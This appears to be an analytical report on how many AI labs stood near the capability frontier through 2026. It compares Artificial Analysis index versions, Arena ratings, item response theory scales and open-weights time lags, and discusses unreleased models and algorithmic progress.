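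Another weakness of a fixed threshold is that labs can keep crossing it while the leader pulls further ahead. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI site, reported a score of 58 for Alibaba's new model, 11 points above its predecessor. DeepSeek reached 53 in August, bringing the number of labs above 50 to at least eight. But Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, pointed out that an Alibaba model with just 27 billion parameters had come within a point of DeepSeek's, which has 1.7 trillion. By then the top score was 63, so a score of 50 was no longer good evidence that a lab was at the frontier.

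The lead passed mostly between Anthropic's own models during these months. Claude Opus 5 edged past Fable 5 in late July, 61 points to 60, which Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) treated as a tie. A patch to the graders in August raised Opus 5 to 63, although Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that most models moved by less than a point. On September 1, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Claude Fable 5.1 at 66 and OpenAI's and xAI's best models at 61 each.

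Two more revisions, versions 4.2 and 4.3, followed within a week. On version 4.2, Artificial Analysis ranked the labs Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Moonshot, Z.ai and Google, in that order. Google had been third in early June. On version 4.3, Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra tied at 53, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 48. DeepSeek's August model was 13 points behind Fable 5.1 on the old tests and 17 behind on the new ones. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro, one of the eleven in June, scored 54 on version 4.0, 42 on version 4.1 and 26 on version 4.3.

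The table collects the counts, all of them calculations. "At least" marks dates for which the published scores don't cover every lab.

| Date | Index version | Top model | Top score | Within 5 points | Within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 3.0 | GPT-5 | 68 | 3 | at least 4 |
| January 2026 | 4.0 | GPT-5.2 | 51 | 3 | at least 4 |
| June 7, 2026 | 4.0 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 4 | 11 |
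| June 9, 2026 | 4.0 | Claude Fable 5 | 64.9 | 2 | 4 |
| July 17, 2026 | 4.1 | Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 3 | at least 6 |
| September 1, 2026 | 4.1.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 3 | at least 5 |
| September 7, 2026 | 4.3 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 3 | at least 3 |

The narrower count stays between two and four throughout, but the labs in it change. Only OpenAI and Anthropic are within 5 points of the top on every date. xAI, Google, Alibaba, Moonshot and Meta are each within that cutoff on some dates but not others. The wider count varies far more, and most of its changes are related to the leader's latest release or the choice of tests.

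### What users' votes show

The Arena is a website where people type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into Elo-style ratings, which don't depend on Artificial Analysis's choice of tests and so provide a separate check on whether the labs are converging.

By this measure, the leading labs are close together. Stanford HAI's 2025 report found that the gap between the first and tenth models fell from about 12% to 5% in the year to early 2025. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the leading labs in March 2026 were Anthropic (1,503), xAI (1,495), Google (1,494) and OpenAI (1,481), followed by Alibaba (1,449) and DeepSeek (1,424). The top four were 22 points apart, down from 97 in the previous report. The best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points, or 2.7%.

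The list of six omits ByteDance and Z.ai, whose respective models Dola-Seed 2.0 Preview (1,464) and GLM-5 (1,454) had higher ratings than Alibaba's best model. At least eight labs were therefore within 80 points of the leader.

Percentages are a poor way to express these gaps, because the rating scale has no natural zero. If the Arena added 1,000 points to every model, nothing about the voting would change, but the American lead would shrink from 2.7% to 1.6%. It is more useful to convert a gap of d points into the share of votes that the stronger model should win, leaving ties aside:

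expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The 39-point gap between the best American and Chinese models meant that voters would be expected to prefer the higher-rated one 56% of the time, not much more often than chance. OpenAI's 205-point lead over Google in early 2023 corresponded to 76%.

Labs look less evenly matched on the Intelligence Index than in the Arena. Mistral's best model was 87 points behind the leader in the Arena, so it should win about 38% of votes between the two. On the index in June, Mistral was 22 points behind the leader and not close to the top eleven labs. xAI was second in the Arena in March, but its Grok 4.20, released that month, scored only 1179 on GDPval-AA, the index's test of office work, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). GPT-5.2 had scored 1428 on that test in January.

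One reason for the disagreement is that many of the things people ask a chatbot are easy for any good model, and when both answers are fine, the vote depends on taste. This narrows the gaps between ratings, however different the models might be on a task that takes hours. Voters also can't easily check answers to hard questions. Someone who asks for a proof may prefer the clearer one, even if it is wrong. Stanford HAI used ratings that the Arena adjusts for style, which should reduce the advantage of long or neatly formatted answers but doesn't help voters judge which proof is correct.

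Labs can also prepare for the Arena, as they can for a fixed test. Singh and colleagues, cited by Stanford HAI, argued that labs could test several variants of a model there before choosing one, and that some labs had better access to the voting data than others. They showed that training on such data improves results on Arena-style tests. Meta faced criticism in 2025 for using special variants of Llama 4 to improve its leaderboard position, though it disputed the claims. Such gains would make a lab look closer to the frontier in the Arena than it is on other work.

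## October to December 2026: harder tests widen the gaps

When Artificial Analysis launched version 5 of the index on October 27, 2026, only Anthropic and OpenAI had models within 5 points of the top score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57. Artificial Analysis reported that the top five models all came from these two labs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was next with 50, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46.

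A cutoff at 90% of the top score also gives two labs. A 10-point cutoff adds Google, for a total of at least three. Meta and xAI may qualify too, but the announcement's text doesn't give their overall scores. Gemini was in sixth place, so neither can have scored above 50, and both were at least 8 points behind the top score. If both scored 48 or more, at least five labs were within 10 points, compared with eleven in early June.

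Some labs fell far behind. DeepSeek and Z.ai were among the eleven in June, but their best downloadable models now scored 32, 26 points behind the leader and below Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, which scored 36. Mistral Large 4 scored 26 when Raschka collected scores on November 2.

### How Kimi's gap grew from 3 points to 12

Moonshot had almost caught up just before version 5 came out. In September its Kimi K3 scored 44 on version 4.3, 9 points behind the leaders, according to a copy of the results in the newsletter The Code. Kimi K3.1 Pro then cut the gap to 3 points on the same version, but it was 12 points behind on version 5.

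Each test's share of that gap is the difference between the two models' scores multiplied by the test's weight. For Terminal-Bench-Science, the calculation is:

(59 − 34) × 0.15 = 3.75 index points

| Evaluation | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.75 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 46% | at most 28% | at least 2.7 |
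| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |
| The other five evaluations | 50% | – | – | at most about 0.9 |

Kimi scored at most 28% on FrontierCode, because Artificial Analysis counted it as an open weights model and 28% was the best result in that group. The last row is the rest of the 12 points, and it could be off by a point because the totals are rounded.

About 11 of the 12 points separating Opus and Kimi come from four tests that were new or revised in version 5. The two models were nearly level overall on the other five tests, which carry half the weight. Four of those five were unchanged from version 4.3.

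The older tests may have hidden a real gap, or the new selection may favour what Anthropic and OpenAI are good at. The gap grew partly because version 5 spreads scores further apart. Artificial Analysis found that the difference between GPT-6.1 Sol's scores at its lowest and highest effort settings doubled from 10 points to 20, and that Claude Sonnet 5.5's rose from 20 to 29. A proportional increase would have widened Kimi's 3-point gap to between 4 and 6 points. The rest of the growth probably reflects Kimi's weakness on the newly added tests.

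There is some independent evidence that older tests overstated the capabilities of models from labs like Moonshot. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open-weights models 8 to 10 months behind the frontier on private tests but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones, probably because labs can prepare for tests they can see.

But private tests can't explain most of Kimi's gap. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond are not private, and together they account for almost 7 of the 12 points. Terminal-Bench-Science was new, so labs had little time to prepare for it. But HLE-Diamond is a cleaned-up version of a well-known public test, and Kimi was furthest behind on it.

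There is also some evidence that the new tests favour the leaders. Five labs each had the top model on at least one of the nine tests, but Anthropic's models led on tests that make up 55% of the index, and OpenAI's led on tests that make up 25%. The other three tests make up only 20%. Kimi scored highest on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (67%), Gemini 4 Argon on AutomationBench-AA (78%), and Meta's Muse Wonder Full on GDP.pdf (33%).

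Still, different weights wouldn't have closed Kimi's gap. If all nine tests counted equally, the four in the table would put Kimi about 10 points behind, not counting any advantage it might have on the other five. Scoring only the hard CritPt problems also had little effect, adding about 0.7 points to the gap if both models reliably solve the 30 easier ones.

Kimi was therefore close to the leaders on much of what the older version measured, but well behind on research science, expert questions and difficult code changes. Someone who mainly wants a model for command-line work has little reason to think Moonshot is far from the frontier, but someone worried about AI that can do scientific research has good reason to think so.

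### Putting different tests on one scale

An average score depends both on how capable a model is and on how hard the tests are. Item response theory separates the two. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, it comes from educational testing, where it allows comparisons between students who sat different exams. Each model gets a capability C, while each test gets a difficulty D and a slope a. In its simplest form, the expected score is:

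expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability (C) equals a test's difficulty (D) should score 50%. The slope (a) determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the observed scores at once. The models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as their tests overlap enough to link them.

Suppose two models have capabilities of 150 and 155, and every test has a slope of 0.1. On an easy test, with difficulty 120, they should score 95.3% and 97.1%, a gap of less than 2 percentage points. On a harder test, with difficulty 150, they should score 50% and 62.2%, a gap of more than 12 points. The gap is almost seven times as large even though the models are the same. A capability estimate avoids this problem, so it is better for tracking labs over time.

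The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this approach, set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Epoch fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, and the scale has no maximum. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. Epoch fits all the results together, so a model's score can change when results for other models are added. Epoch combines its own tests with public leaderboards and the labs' own reports, whereas Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the Progress Index as an item response theory estimate based on the company's evaluations.

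Summing up a model in one number is a simplification. Kimi beat every other model on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but got barely half the leader's score on Terminal-Bench-Science, and no single capability value fits both results well. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low overall score despite being very capable in its own field.

### Three months behind, or twelve points

Kimi looks closer to the frontier when the gap is measured in time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the Progress Index to find when a publicly available proprietary model first matched each open weights model. On December 3, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's new open weights model, Ergo, had 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

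These latest standings give a larger count than the October results. With a six-month cutoff, Anthropic, Moonshot and Amazon qualify on these scores. OpenAI and Google very probably do too, since their best models beat Kimi on version 5, and that brings the count to at least five labs. A three-month cutoff would exclude Moonshot by two days, although it was only 64 days behind on November 4, when Kimi's weights became public. A lab's lag grows by a day every day until it releases a better model, so a count based on a cutoff in months also depends on the date.

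A three-month lag and a 12-point gap can both be right if the frontier is moving quickly. Fable 5 had at least 323 points on the Progress Index in June. Raschka describes Kimi, which has 337, as on par with Fable 5.1, which came out in September. That suggests the frontier rose by no more than about 14 points between June and September, and then by about 31 in the next three months. On those figures, if a lab stayed exactly three months behind, its gap in points would have more than doubled.

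Time lags show no clear trend toward zero. Raschka puts the lag at release at 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek R1, 95 for Kimi K3, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Ergo. These are selected releases, and most labs' other models would be further behind. The figures also compare open weights models with proprietary ones, so they are only a rough guide to the gap between the leading lab and the rest.

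Epoch AI's results are similar. It had earlier estimated that open weights models lagged by three months on average, or about 7 points on its scale, roughly the gap between o3 and GPT-5. For the period since January 2026, it put the average at four months and 8 points. The change is small, but it doesn't support the idea that open weights models are steadily catching up.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) was more optimistic, with a headline that open models had "caught up on capability and price". Mozilla, which campaigns for open source software, put the September 1 gap at 5 points on Epoch's scale. That is smaller than Epoch's average, but Mozilla also wrote that the gap "resets every release cycle", so a figure for one day is weak evidence of the trend.

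### Stable rankings, unstable distances

The choice of tests also affects scales based on item response theory. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built one from 4,605 benchmark scores for 782 models to measure how quickly AI prices were falling for a given level of capability. Ten older benchmarks, called anchors, linked earlier models to later ones. Zhu checked whether models released in different years did better or worse on each anchor than their overall capability would predict. The check could cover nine of the anchors, and six failed. This would be expected if later models had trained on the questions, but models from different years also differ in other ways.

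Zhu then removed the six and recalculated the results. The order of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.998 (1 would mean no change). But the distances between them changed enough to affect the price results. With the simplest of Zhu's three methods, the extra price associated with a standard step up in capability fell by about half, and the estimated annual fall in prices shrank from 0.89 to 0.38 on a logarithmic scale. The method Zhu had chosen in advance gave a smaller change, which could have been due to chance.

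The number of labs near the frontier depends on these distances. Suppose three labs score 100, 96 and 91 on one set of tests and 100, 94 and 88 on another. The ranking is the same, but the number of labs within 5 points of the top falls from two to one. Zhu wasn't counting labs, so the study doesn't show how much any particular count would change. It also found that capability estimates were most precise for the strongest models, because more people test them. Estimates for labs whose models have few independent results deserve less confidence.

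### Models the public can't test

The leading labs' unreleased models are ahead of the public frontier. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures for the company's models going back to GPT-3.5, including one it had not released. Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December with the company's own data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Kaplan's charts included unreleased models from August, September and November, and that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model.

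Counting unreleased models could reduce the number of labs near the frontier, much as counting o3 before its release would have done in early 2025. How much is unclear, because Kaplan and Pachocki published figures only for their own companies, and other labs may have better models than they have released. Raschka makes a similar point about the lags, since labs may have reached a given score with a private model before any public model did.

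Both companies' figures include pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training (lower is better). OpenAI measured its loss on text from its own codebase, so the figure shows how fast the company is improving but not how it ranks against other labs. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. As Kaplan notes, pretraining loss leaves out the second stage of training, where models learn much of what makes them useful. So the faster fall in loss doesn't mean capability is growing seven times as fast.

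### Do better methods help followers or leaders?

Training that takes less computing power should help other labs catch up. 机器之心 reported that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said most Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 operations in training, often far less. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of the recent growth in capabilities. If a frontier model doesn't need an enormous training run, a lab with less computing power could build one once it had learned the right methods, as DeepSeek did with reasoning.

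The difficulty is learning them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The company evidently believes it knows useful things its competitors don't. A lab can also use its unreleased models for its own research, an advantage outsiders can't buy.

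Computing power may matter even when the method is known. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses techniques that bring larger gains in larger training runs. In one example, with invented numbers, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10^25. The paper is about whether AI research could accelerate itself, but the same effect would mean that a lab with little computing power benefits less from copying a leader's idea. Such ideas would also be harder to discover, because small experiments would not reveal them. This fits Kaplan's view that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, even though the final training runs are smaller than outsiders had assumed.

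Kimi's 64-day lag in November is good evidence that at least one follower could still match a leader's public model quickly, whether by copying its methods or by finding its own. The faster fall in OpenAI's loss and the jump on the Progress Index suggest that the leaders were also improving unusually fast. Moonshot would have to speed up too to keep its gap in points from growing.
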